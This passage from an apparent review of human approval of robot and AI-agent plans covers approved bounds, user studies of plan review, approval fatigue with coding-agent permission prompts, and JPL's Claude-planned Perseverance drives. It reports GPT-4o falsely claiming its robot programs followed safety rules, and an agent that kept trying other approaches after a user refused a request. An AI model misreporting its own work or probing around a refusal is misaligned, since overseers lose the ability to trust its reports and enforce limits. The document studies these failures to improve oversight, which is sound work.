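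Existing systems implement parts of this rule. Cybo-Waiter limits how often the robot can retry a step, Robust-TAMP keeps the goal fixed, and AuthGuard-R requires more approvals as an action's risk score rises. But designers set these limits. None of these systems lets the person approving the plan accept a set of permitted changes and then asks that person again when the robot needs a change outside that set. The evidence for the fourth rule therefore comes from its separate parts, and the effect of the whole rule on success, accidents and workload is still unknown.

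### An illustrative workload

The following numbers are invented, but they show why the choice of rule matters. A task has ten steps, and each step has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. Every failure leads to one replan, and the repair always works. The expected number of replans per task is

10 × 0.1 = 1,

and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

One person supervises 20 robots, each of which does six tasks an hour. That makes 120 tasks and, on average, 120 replans an hour. At 30 seconds per review, approving the replans takes the whole hour. Approving the original 120 plans would take a second person another hour, unless the robots can reuse plans.

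| Rule | Re-approvals per hour | Time for them | Effect on the 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow any replan | 0 | 0 minutes | All continue, about 78 of them with unapproved changes |
| Stop on any deviation | 0 | 0 minutes | About 42 finish and 78 stop |
| Re-approve every change | 120 | 60 minutes | All can continue, but robots wait for answers |
| Re-approve outside bounds that cover 80% of changes | 24 | 12 minutes | All can continue, with shorter waits |

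The second rule seems to take little time only because the table leaves out the time needed to deal with 78 stopped robots. The third would be worse in practice than it appears in the table, because failures do not occur at even intervals. If five robots fail together, the last waits at least two minutes before its review begins, and a supervisor who is busy for the full hour has no time to catch up.

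More reliable robots would reduce reviews as much as bounds do if each step failed 2% of the time instead of 10%. The third rule would then also require 24 reviews an hour. IteraPlan's results fall between these cases. Its 44 rewrites in 120 tests would have taken 22 minutes to review at the same 30 seconds each, although that is an optimistic time for reading a revised program.

### Making approved bounds hold

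A person who accepts bounds approves every plan inside them. If *B* is the set of permitted plans, the approval is sound only if

*T*(*P*′) ⊆ *A* for every plan *P*′ in *B*,

where *T*(*P*′) is the set of trajectories that the plan could produce and *A* is the set the approver would accept. Wider bounds mean fewer questions but more plans that have to be acceptable. A phrase such as "use any suitable cloth" is quick to approve and may include a wedding dress.

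The software needs a stored copy of the approved plan and has to compare every revision with that copy. Comparing each revision with the one before it is not enough. The assembly system in *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* tries to minimise the plan-edit distance *d*, a measure of how much one plan differs from another, between the new plan and the previous one. That avoids needless disruption. As a bound, however, it would allow the plan to drift, because after *n* changes

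*d*(*P*ₙ, *P*₀) ≤ *d*(*P*₁, *P*₀) + *d*(*P*₂, *P*₁) + … + *d*(*P*ₙ, *P*ₙ₋₁),

and the total on the right can keep growing. Five changes of one step each could replace half of a ten-step plan, though no single change looked large. Edit distance also ignores meaning. Replacing water with bleach is one edit.

Some bounds require the robot to monitor the world as well as the plan:

- **Objects.** The robot has to track the particular sponge that the person approved, since another object may match the same description.
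- **Places.** It needs its own position and the edges of the permitted area.
- **Speed and force.** It has to measure these throughout the movement, because a check at the end of the step comes too late.
- **People.** It has to detect them in time to stop.
- **Retries and time.** It needs a count that continues across rewrites. If every new plan resets the count, three permitted retries can become 30.

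Detection takes time, so the software has to act before the robot reaches a bound. Suppose an arm must stay at least half a metre from people. It is moving at 0.5 metres per second towards someone who is approaching at one metre per second, and the system takes 0.2 seconds to react. The gap shrinks by 30 centimetres before the arm starts to brake, so the system has to start responding when the person is at least 80 centimetres away, with a further allowance for braking.

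The language model that proposes a change should not be the only check on whether the change is within bounds. If it mistakes the towel for a sponge when it writes the plan, it will probably make the same mistake when it checks the plan. Separate software can compare object identities and step counts, and the controller can enforce limits on speed and force. Qin and colleagues describe two existing systems with related checks. ETA blocks an action unless the robot has the required evidence that it is holding or attached to an object. A-RAM, a manufacturing system, records the robot's state and compares it with the selected plan during execution.

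The robot's sensors also limit which bounds a person can usefully approve. An owner might want the robot to avoid anything hot, but a robot with only ordinary cameras can't reliably tell a hot pan from a cold one. Its designers could instead offer a bound it can enforce, such as staying away from the hob, and have it ask before going closer.

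## Studies of people reviewing plans

A reviewer can approve a faulty plan or reject a sound one, so measuring the value of a review takes two error rates. Suppose that a share *p* of a robot's plans are faulty, and that the reviewer rejects a share *b* of the faulty plans and a share *g* of the sound ones. The share of approved plans that are faulty is then

*p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)].

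If *b* equals *g*, the result is *p*. The robot carries out fewer plans, but the approved plans are as likely to be faulty as those submitted for review. Researchers often record instead whether people trust a planner, finish their task or like the interface, but these don't measure how many faults people catch.

### Plausible plans for everyday tasks

The most detailed evidence comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), which reports an experiment with a software assistant rather than a robot. The 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. The actions were simulated, so no money moved.

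The experiment varied how much people took part in planning and execution. During planning, some people received the assistant's plan as it stood, while others could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. During execution, some received only the results, while others checked every action and could let it proceed, give feedback or specify a different one. Combining these options produced four groups of 60 to 64 people each.

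Participants also answered whether they trusted that executing the plan would give a correct outcome. He and colleagues compared the answer with their own rating of the plan, where 5 out of 5 meant that it covered the whole task in all the necessary detail. A person's calibrated trust in a plan is

- 1 if the person trusts a plan with a rating of 5, or distrusts a plan with a lower rating;
- 0 otherwise.

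The table gives average scores. Where an edited plan has two ratings, the first is from people whose assistant then worked automatically, and the second is from people who also checked its actions.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Calibrated trust in the plan, across the four groups | Correct results, no user involvement | Correct results, users involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
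| 1. Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0.11–0.27 | 0% | 13% |
| 2. Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 0.11–0.21 | 78% | 75% |
| 3. Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 0.03–0.10 | 44% | 52% |
| 4. Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 0.80–0.97 | 95% | 82% |
| 5. Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 0.82–0.90 | 98% | 90% |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 0.75–0.85 | 6% | 22% |

Calibrated trust was between 0.03 and 0.27 on the three tasks with flawed plans and between 0.75 and 0.97 on the three with good ones. The scores differed this much because most people trusted every plan, whether it was good or flawed. Anyone who trusted all six original plans would average 0.5, and each group averaged 0.50 or 0.51.

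The 127 people who could not edit the plans all judged the same set, so their answers give an estimate of how often people would reject flawed plans and sound ones. On average, they distrusted about 13% of each. If they had rejected the plans they distrusted, the share of flawed plans among those left would have stayed about the same. The flawed plans were for the three riskier tasks, where people had most reason to be careful.

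Calibrated trust is a harsh measure in some cases. The plan for the credit card bill had a rating of only 3, but the assistant made the payment correctly 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency task shows a clearer failure of judgement. Its plan put two transactions into one step, and because the assistant could take only one action per step, it always missed one of them. Nobody got a correct result without editing the plan, yet 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

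The faulty plan looked complete because it mentioned both transactions, but it put them in one step. The tutorial had explained that each step becomes one action, but people had to remember this rule and apply it to a sentence that made sense in English. Someone who approves "pick up the sponge" has a similar problem, because they can't tell from the phrase that SayCan's controller may also drive the robot's base. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the user can still edit the plan. In the currency task, seeing one action beside a step with two transactions would have made the fault much easier to notice.

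### What happened when people edited the plans

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the worst plan's rating from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, but lowered the rating of the perfect alarm plan from 5.0 to 4.3 or 4.8. When people edited the alarm plan and the assistant then worked automatically, correct results fell from 95% to 75%. Across all six tasks, the average plan rating fell from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7.

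These participants were willing to intervene but often did so in the wrong place. The interface may have encouraged this, since people who see buttons for changing a plan may feel they should use them. Frequent edits or rejections are therefore poor evidence of careful review unless someone checks whether they remove real faults. Other participants barely reviewed the plans. One found the planning stage hard and mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

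Taking part also increased people's mental load, which He and colleagues measured with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Involvement in planning increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and involvement in execution affected people's ratings of their effort and performance. People were also less confident about whichever stage they had worked on. Their calibrated trust did not improve, as it might have if lower confidence had made them more suspicious of flawed plans.

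For the trip to Japan, better plan review could not have prevented the errors, because the plan was right. The assistant made them during execution, when it often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. With no user involvement, 6% of the results were correct. Checking each action helped people catch these errors, but only about 23% of their results were correct, whether or not they had also edited the plan.

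Execution errors were common in the other tasks too. Of 717 attempts with a perfect plan, 235 produced a wrong result. In about half of those, the assistant chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, and in most of the rest it failed to produce a valid action. He et al. conclude that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning, although the improvement was statistically significant only for the trip to Japan.

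The experiment probably underestimates some reviewers. Its participants were crowd workers whose only stake was their pay and a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan or correct result, and accurate answers about trust earned no bonus. A parent who sees a robot arm near a child has much more reason to pay attention, and the specialists who review rover plans at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have training that crowd workers lack. The study also measured something broader than yes-or-no approval, because participants could edit a plan but could not refuse it. Newer models write better plans than GPT-3.5, which lowers *p*, the share of faulty plans, but does not make people better at finding the remaining faults.

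### Accepting or rejecting a robot's plan

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured error detection more directly. They showed 30 people plans for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms, asked them to accept or reject each plan, and gave them a bonus for correct decisions.

Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always correct. The others used GPT-4o, and half their plans were wrong. With the basic GPT-4o planner, participants decided before they learned whether the plan was correct. They made the right decision 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

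That figure combines accepted sound plans with rejected faulty ones, but the results for the conventional planner help separate the two. All of its plans were correct, and people accepted 88% of them and rejected 12%. If they rejected sound GPT-4o plans equally often, they must have caught about 64% of the faulty ones. Their approval would then reduce the share of faulty plans from 50% to about 29%, by the formula above. The true catch rate may be higher, because people trusted GPT-4o less and may have rejected more of its sound plans.

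These participants did much better than those in He and colleagues' study, probably for two reasons. They earned money for spotting faults, and the puzzle contained everything they needed to find them. A reader who tracks the robot's position can see that it cannot pick up a ball in a room it has not entered, but a kitchen plan depends on facts that nobody has written down, such as whether the gripper can hold a wet sponge.

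With explanations, accuracy on GPT-4o's plans rose from 76% to 88%. However, the researchers had written the explanations themselves, and people could read in them whether the plan was correct and what was wrong with it before deciding. The result therefore measures how often people followed a reliable verdict, not how well they found faults, and about 12% of their decisions were still wrong. A real robot could offer such an explanation only if its software had already found the fault, and then it should not ask for approval of that plan.

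In another version, people chose which of two lines GPT-4o would rewrite the plan from, then judged the new plan. Their accuracy was only 69%, but their trust in the planner averaged 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the basic planner. The differences in accuracy and trust were not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suspect that people assumed the revised plan had been corrected and read it less critically. A larger study should test this, since many robot systems invite users to comment on a plan and then approve the new version.

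### Robot programs with automatic checks

Some faults are almost impossible to see in a plan or program, such as a joint that moves too fast. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, tested whether automatic warnings about such faults help people write better programs. Eighteen people used GPT-4o to program a robot arm for recycling, sorting apples and preparing breakfast. One group could use five "critics", pieces of software that check the robot's simulated motions:

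- **Speed:** whether any part of the arm moves faster than recommended.
- **Space use:** how much of the permitted workspace the arm sweeps through.
- **Gripper pose:** whether the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point, which could spear someone.
- **Collision:** whether the gripper hits an object or comes too close.
- **Pinch points:** whether parts of the robot come close enough together to trap a hand.

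The critics, like formal verification, can find a fault before the physical robot moves, but they check one simulated run rather than every possible run. If a critic raised a warning, the user could press a button to have GPT-4o revise the program.

Each program received up to two points from each critic, for a maximum of ten:

| Task | With critics | Without critics |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 |
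| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 |

The differences for recycling and sorting were statistically significant, but the difference for breakfast was not. The same critics that gave one group warnings also scored both groups' programs. The study therefore shows that people who saw the warnings produced programs with fewer of the faults the critics look for. It does not measure how well people detect errors, and no one has compared the critics' verdicts with those of robotics experts. Even with the warnings, the average program lost more than three points, so at least two critics still flagged it.

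Some participants relied on the critics instead of reviewing the plans themselves. One admitted to being "kind of lazy" and pressing the buttons again if a fix didn't work. Another ignored the speed warnings because they assumed the robot would be behind a barrier. Relying on a critic is sensible for joint speeds, which people cannot judge by reading code, but less so for the purpose of the task, which the critics do not check. In one case, the arm got stuck avoiding an object that a person would have moved over.

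Kim and colleagues also tried putting the critics' rules into GPT-4o's instructions and having it check its own programs. It often wrote that it had followed the rules when it had not, for example that it had reduced the speed of a program that still moved the robot unsafely. These programs averaged 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 when the external critics examined the motions. The external critics also prompted more rewrites, five per task instead of about two, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, an approver should not treat a model's description of its own program as a safety check.

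*SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) moved even more of the checking to software. A second language model assesses each program before a simulated robot runs it, and the person sees a summary afterwards. Twelve people with little or no programming experience used this system and a simpler one without the checks. When rearranging objects, 92% succeeded with SkillComposer and 50% with the simpler system. The average number of requests was 1.9 with SkillComposer and 5.8 with the simpler system.

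SkillComposer had no such advantage when the robot had to feed someone. Its success rate was 67%, compared with 75% for the simpler system, probably because people needed to make small, quick corrections near the end. Eleven participants preferred SkillComposer overall. Its average usability score was 72.1 out of 100, compared with 61.4 for the simpler system, but the difference was not statistically significant. People did not approve the programs before they ran, so the study provides no estimate of how many faults they would have noticed.

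*Navigating Task Complexity*, a Delft master's thesis (Dicke, 2026), gives an indication of how many faulty plans might reach a reviewer. In the study, 226 engineering students wrote instructions for guiding a four-legged robot past obstacles on a grid. With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 61.0% of the instructions produced a path that hit an obstacle. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, 31.7% did.

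The software drew each path as a dashed line on a map, and an operator had to confirm that it was safe before the robot could move. Dicke scored the plans automatically and did not test whether operators noticed the bad ones. Such a test would have been favourable to human review, because a line through an obstacle is among the easiest planning errors to see. The thesis therefore measures plan quality but not error detection, trust or usability.

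The students helped most by writing detailed instructions, before there was a plan to review. On the hardest task, the robot had to visit four checkpoints in order without entering any square twice, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 22.0% of the time. Instructions that gave at least three points along the route succeeded about 35% of the time, compared with 15% for those that stated only the goal. The students chose how much detail to give, so those who gave more may also have understood the task better.

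None of these robot studies tested reviewers on deliberately misleading plans. The faults came from the models' limitations, and the flaws in the software plans studied by He and colleagues were also a model's mistakes. Reviewers may therefore do worse than these results suggest when someone has designed a plan to look harmless.

### Text, code, simulation and augmented reality

Researchers could find out which preview format works best by planting faults in one set of robot plans, showing the same plans in each format, and counting how many faults people catch. Most experiments with robot previews have tested other things. Schroder and colleagues, for example, compared SHRIMP's simulated preview with a version that showed no plan, so their study cannot separate the benefit of simulation from the benefit of seeing a plan in any form.

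Augmented reality adds computer graphics to a person's view of the real room. *Online and Offline Robot Programming via Augmented Reality Workspaces* (2021) describes a study of 18 people who used a smartphone to program a robot to remove pegs. The study compared programming the real robot with programming a virtual copy. The researchers left out an ordinary screen interface because earlier comparisons had found augmented reality promising for speed, accuracy and effort. Those are good reasons to use augmented reality for programming, but a person can write a program quickly and still overlook a dangerous movement in someone else's program.

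*Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) describes an experiment that measured how safe people feel around a moving robot. Participants wore a headset that first showed nothing extra, then the robot's position, then its position and intended movement. Because everyone saw the displays in the same order, practice could have affected the comparison. A display that makes people feel safe also may not help them notice that the robot is going the wrong way.

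*Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021) has the design closest to a test of error detection. A person wearing a headset hands an object to a robot, and the headset can show the robot's estimate of the object's position and its planned grasp. In some trials, the researchers introduce an error, so the robot reaches for the wrong place and the person has to move the object into the gripper. When the headset displays the graphics, people can see the mistake in the planned grasp. In the comparison condition, they wear the headset with no graphics and have to judge from the arm's movement. Researchers could adapt this design to study approval by asking people to reject any grasp that would miss.

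Simulated previews have a further problem when they depend on the robot's own cameras. *What you see is (not) what you get* (2023) considers cases in which the robot's virtual model is missing an object that is visible in the room. A preview would then show the arm moving through empty space where a glass actually stands. The paper proposes an experiment in which people correct such errors in virtual reality or on a screen and then view the planned path, and notes that very few robot studies had directly compared virtual reality with screens. With either display, the approver has to compare the preview with the room, which is difficult from another building.

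### How often people accept prompts from software agents

Software agents ask for approval far more often than robots do. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts, and manual review "can become habitual".

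A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If only 1% of commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic was also explaining why it had made automatic screening the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

Tests with dangerous commands are more informative. Hyrax, a software blog that summarises Anthropic's data, reports that testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic screen blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A robot supervisor handling 120 re-approvals an hour, as in the earlier invented example, would reach 50 prompts in 25 minutes. Robot supervisors may not tire at the same rate, but designers should test how quickly they do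 before relying on them for a whole shift.

Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, and infers that developers read the plans carefully but click through the prompts. If so, this would favour asking a person to approve a robot's whole plan once instead of each step. But developers may also reject a sound plan because they want a different approach or have thought of something to add. Edits damaged perfect plans in He and colleagues' study, so not every objection should be counted as a fault found.

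The amount of information in the prompt may also explain part of the difference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while prompts for single commands often show just one line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a short, familiar command that runs whatever the file contains. The `parse_obj` line in the robot program that moved a red block was similar, because most of what mattered was in code the approver had not seen.

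That paper analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had not made the command's effects clear. Some reports involved both problems. Unclear prompts may lead users to let the agent act without asking, since people have little reason to keep reading prompts they cannot understand.

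Reviewers of finished code also tend to become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who decide whether to accept code changes written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely. The paper finds that the pattern in reviewers' comments fits habit better than well-founded trust, though some reviewers may have learned that the agent's work was good. It recommends rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. A company with a fleet of robots could do both.

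*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit. A robot could do the same by proposing a tea towel after its owner has refused a bath towel. The owner's refusal should include a reason that the software can apply to later plans, such as "use only sponges".

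With experience, many users stop approving individual actions. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which covers the same research, reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They appear to supervise the work as it happens instead of approving it in advance. This suits code because people can often restore an earlier version, but it is riskier with a robot, which may break a glass before anyone can stop it.

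Another way to deal with tiring prompts is to let people approve limits instead of single actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested one such system, Conleash, with 16 users of software agents. Only three normally read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. They granted limited-scope permissions 3.5 times as often with Conleash as with the comparison system. They could also write rules in plain language, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else, and the software enforced these rules while the agent worked.

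This study is the closest evidence on the approved bounds that a robot's owner might set. It suggests that people who ignore prompts will still set limits if the interface makes it easy. The software in the study could identify a file by its name, but a robot would have to recognise a physical object, such as the right sponge.

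## Plan approval in working practice: Mars rovers, factories and surgery

Most of the reviewers in these studies had little training and little at stake. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, specialists plan and check every drive of the Mars rover Perseverance, and one bad route could end the mission. In December 2025 they checked two routes that Anthropic's language model Claude had planned as a series of waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first AI-planned drives on another world.

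Nobody on Earth can steer the rover as it drives. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, puts the one-way signal time at roughly 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the planets are. In December it was about 20. The second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of 98 metres an hour. Even if an engineer had watched the pictures as they arrived and reacted at once, the rover would have gone another 65 metres before the order to stop reached it. The review before transmission was therefore the last time a person could prevent a mistake on that drive.

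### How Claude and the engineers prepared the route

Human drivers have planned rover routes for 28 years. They study the terrain and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. JPL and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe how the work went for the two December drives:

1. Engineers gave Claude data and lessons from their years of driving the rover.
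2. Claude analysed images from a camera in orbit, along with data on the slope of the ground, and picked out bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language from an earlier Mars mission.
4. It criticised its own route and revised the waypoints.
5. Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables.
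6. Engineers reviewed the route, changed parts of it and sent the plan to Mars.

The fourth step is weak evidence of safety, because a model can misjudge its own work, as GPT-4o did in the RoboCritics study. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports how many errors Claude found in its own routes.

The simulation is stronger evidence because it did not depend on Claude's judgement. JPL used it to check that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards. The number of variables measures how much of the rover the engineers checked, but not how well the simulation represented the ground. A simulator can predict trouble with a sand ripple only if its terrain data include the ripple.

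### What the reviewers changed

Anthropic reports that the engineers needed to make only minor changes. In one place, the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the engineers split the route more precisely there. They presumably set the waypoints closer together, which would leave the rover less room to stray into the sand.

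The drivers had information that the planner lacked, and this probably mattered as much as their skill. An equally experienced driver with only the orbital images might not have changed the corridor Claude drew. The participants in He and colleagues' study had no such advantage because they judged each plan mainly from its text.

JPL's account omits these changes. It describes a route made "without the input of human route planners" and states that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Taken literally, both statements conflict with Anthropic's account. They also fit poorly with NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, which states that the rover's drivers set the first part of the 10 December route themselves, using images the rover had taken of the ground ahead. Most likely, JPL was describing Claude's draft and the orbital data behind it, while Anthropic was describing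 the plan after review.

Kuthunur, in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, reports that AI can plan rover routes safely "without manual input" and does not mention the reviewers' changes, so a reader could conclude that the review was a formality.

"Minor" is also hard to interpret. Moving a waypoint by a metre is a small edit, but it could keep a wheel out of soft sand. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. JPL could find out how much the edits mattered by simulating Claude's original route and the edited one over terrain that includes the ripples, then comparing the risks.

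The order of the checks matters too. Anthropic describes the simulation first and then the review. If the drivers edited the route after simulating it, they would have had to simulate it again for the result to apply to the plan they sent.

The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend on route planning. Anthropic, which has an interest in a high figure, published the estimate, and neither organisation has released timings. Some of the saving could also come from less careful review. Drivers have to study the ground to draw a route themselves, but they may look mainly at the line when checking a finished one.

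### What the approved route left to the rover

The rover chose its own path between the waypoints. Perseverance's navigation software looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). It checks each wheel separately against the height of the terrain and picks a path without obstacles. Clubic's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* puts the number of possible paths at about 1,700 before each manoeuvre. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, an animation of the 10 December drive, shows possible paths as black lines fanning out in front of the rover and changing from moment to moment. The reviewers could not have seen these paths in advance, because the software computed them from images the rover took on the way.

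How closely the rover follows an approved route depends on the drive mode. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distance driven in each mode up to 11 December 2025, the day after the second AI-planned drive:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around hazards it detects and around areas that planners have ruled out | 31.9 km | 75% |
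| Guarded | Follows the route and stops if there is an obstacle | 0.3 km | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth and ignores its own hazard detection | 9.9 km | 23% |

JPL often gives a higher figure, more than 90%, for autonomous driving. That figure appears to include stretches where the software evaluated the terrain but did not steer.

In unguarded mode, the approved plan determines the rover's path most completely, but the rover will drive into any rock on that path that the planners missed. In the first mode, the planners know less about the path, but the rover is better protected. The rover should therefore follow the plan exactly only where people have better information about the ground than its cameras provide.

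The planners draw "keep-in zones" on the map, and NASA explains that the rover's self-driving software may choose routes only inside them. In daily use, then, the planners approve bounds for the route. They can't check every path the software might choose within a zone, so they rely on hazard detection to rule out unsafe ones.

For more than two years after landing, Perseverance carried out its activities at times set by the team on Earth. In October 2023 it switched to On Board Planner, scheduling software that adjusts the timetable to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. This keeps the schedule up to date when an activity finishes early, but the people who approve the plan no longer know exactly when each activity will happen.

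### Planned and actual paths

NASA's map of the 10 December drive shows seven waypoints, with the planned path in magenta and the actual path in orange. NASA describes the two paths as "very closely matching" but gives no figure for the distance between them. The magenta line shows where the wheels would go if the rover followed the "AI-processed waypoints", so it is unclear whether the line includes the drivers' changes.

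A close match could result from a good plan or from easy ground, where the rover would have little to avoid. In 2023, people planned a route over harder ground, through a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. The straight-line route, with two stops for science, measured 520 metres. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) reports that the rover drove 759 metres, 46% more, and that much of the extra distance came from steering around rocks that were not visible from orbit.

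The 46% shows that the amount of detail in the orbital images limits how much a route can settle in advance, whoever draws it. It does not measure how far the rover departed from its plan, since a sensible plan would not have been perfectly straight. The detours at Snowdrift Peak were also a success, because a rover that kept to the line would have hit the rocks.

### When the ground defeats the plan

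Expert reviewers can all misjudge the same plan. During the climb out of the crater, the team planned a route up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees called Summerland Trail. Maimone and colleagues recall that the team first thought it would be simple, because it was only moderately steep and looked much like ground rovers had crossed before. The soil was far looser than expected, and many drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much, even after the planners raised the slip limits. The planners then noticed rocks showing through on the northern side of the hill, where they thought the ground might be less slippery. The rover reached that side by driving across the slope and sometimes backwards, and eventually got to the top.

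No language model helped plan that route, but a reviewer could miss a similar mistake in an AI-planned one. The drivers caught the sand ripples in December because another set of images showed them. At Summerland Trail, the images did not show how much grip the soil would give, so a second reviewer would have had no more information than the first. The slip limits still protected the rover because they respond to what the wheels do rather than how the ground looks.

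These limits also work as approved bounds. Perseverance steers around a rock without human input, but if it slips too far, it ends the drive, and people have to plan the next attempt.

People may also have good reasons to loosen a limit. Near the highest point of the climb, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that it often could not measure its movement from its camera images, and two drives stopped early. For the third drive, the planners switched off the usual stop and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because the ground had proved firm and the rover's mechanical design lets it free itself even after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. Measurements returned to normal after the first 26 metres of that drive. The planners could make this decision because they knew what the limit was for, which someone shown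 only a warning and a button to dismiss it would not know.

### What two successful drives can show

The December drives show that a language model can write a route that experts accept after some changes, and that a rover can then complete it beyond the reach of human control. They give almost no information about how often such a route would fail. If the true failure rate were 78%, two drives in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time, since

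(1 − 0.78)² ≈ 0.05.

The two drives covered 456 metres, about 1% of the distance Perseverance had driven by then. The engineers' simulation and review give better reason to expect a low failure rate than these two drives do.

The drives also don't show how much Claude, the reviewers and the rover each contributed. Claude's draft may have been safe without changes, the edit in the corridor may have saved the drive, or the rover's navigation software may have been able to avoid the ripples anyway. JPL could learn more by having Claude draft routes for many past drives, counting the faults, and recording which ones reviewers find before seeing what the rover encountered.

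Claude's routes have not replaced the usual practice. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), published in October, still describes waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". Clubic's account of the rover's autonomy names only the two December drives as planned by Claude.

Organisations also tend to publicise first successes more readily than near misses, so incident reports are important for balance. If an approved plan led to harm, designers could learn about approval from the incident only if investigators knew the plan as the approver saw it, any changes made after approval, and the motions the robot made. Without the first two, investigators could not tell whether the reviewer missed a fault or the fault arose later. A household robot that logged only "task failed" would give them none of this information. JPL keeps unusually good records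 for this purpose. The animation of the 10 December drive comes from a tool that shows its drivers why the rover chose one path over another.

### Slow trials in factories

Before a new factory program runs automatically, a technician can check the robot's motions by trying it on the real robot at reduced speed, a check that JPL does not have. The international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, caps the speed in this manual mode at 250 millimetres per second. The technician holds a switch that stops the robot when released.

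The low speed gives the technician time to react. If it takes half a second to notice a problem and let go of the switch, a tool moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres in that time. At two metres per second, it would travel a metre, and the technician would react too late to prevent a collision.

A slow trial tests the program together with the controller, so the technician approves movements and not just a description of them. Even someone who can't read the code would be able to spot the effect of a wrong sign in a coordinate, or an arm that swings through a doorway. But some faults appear only at full speed. A gripper that holds a part during a slow turn may throw it during a fast one, and a fast arm needs more room to stop.

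The trial is worthwhile because the factory then runs the same program many times in surroundings arranged for the robot. An hour of testing adds only about a third of a second per cycle when spread over 10,000 cycles. A language-model robot that writes a new plan for every request would need a new trial for each one. It could instead test its skills slowly in advance, but that would not test the order in which a later plan combines them.

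### A new plan when tissue moves

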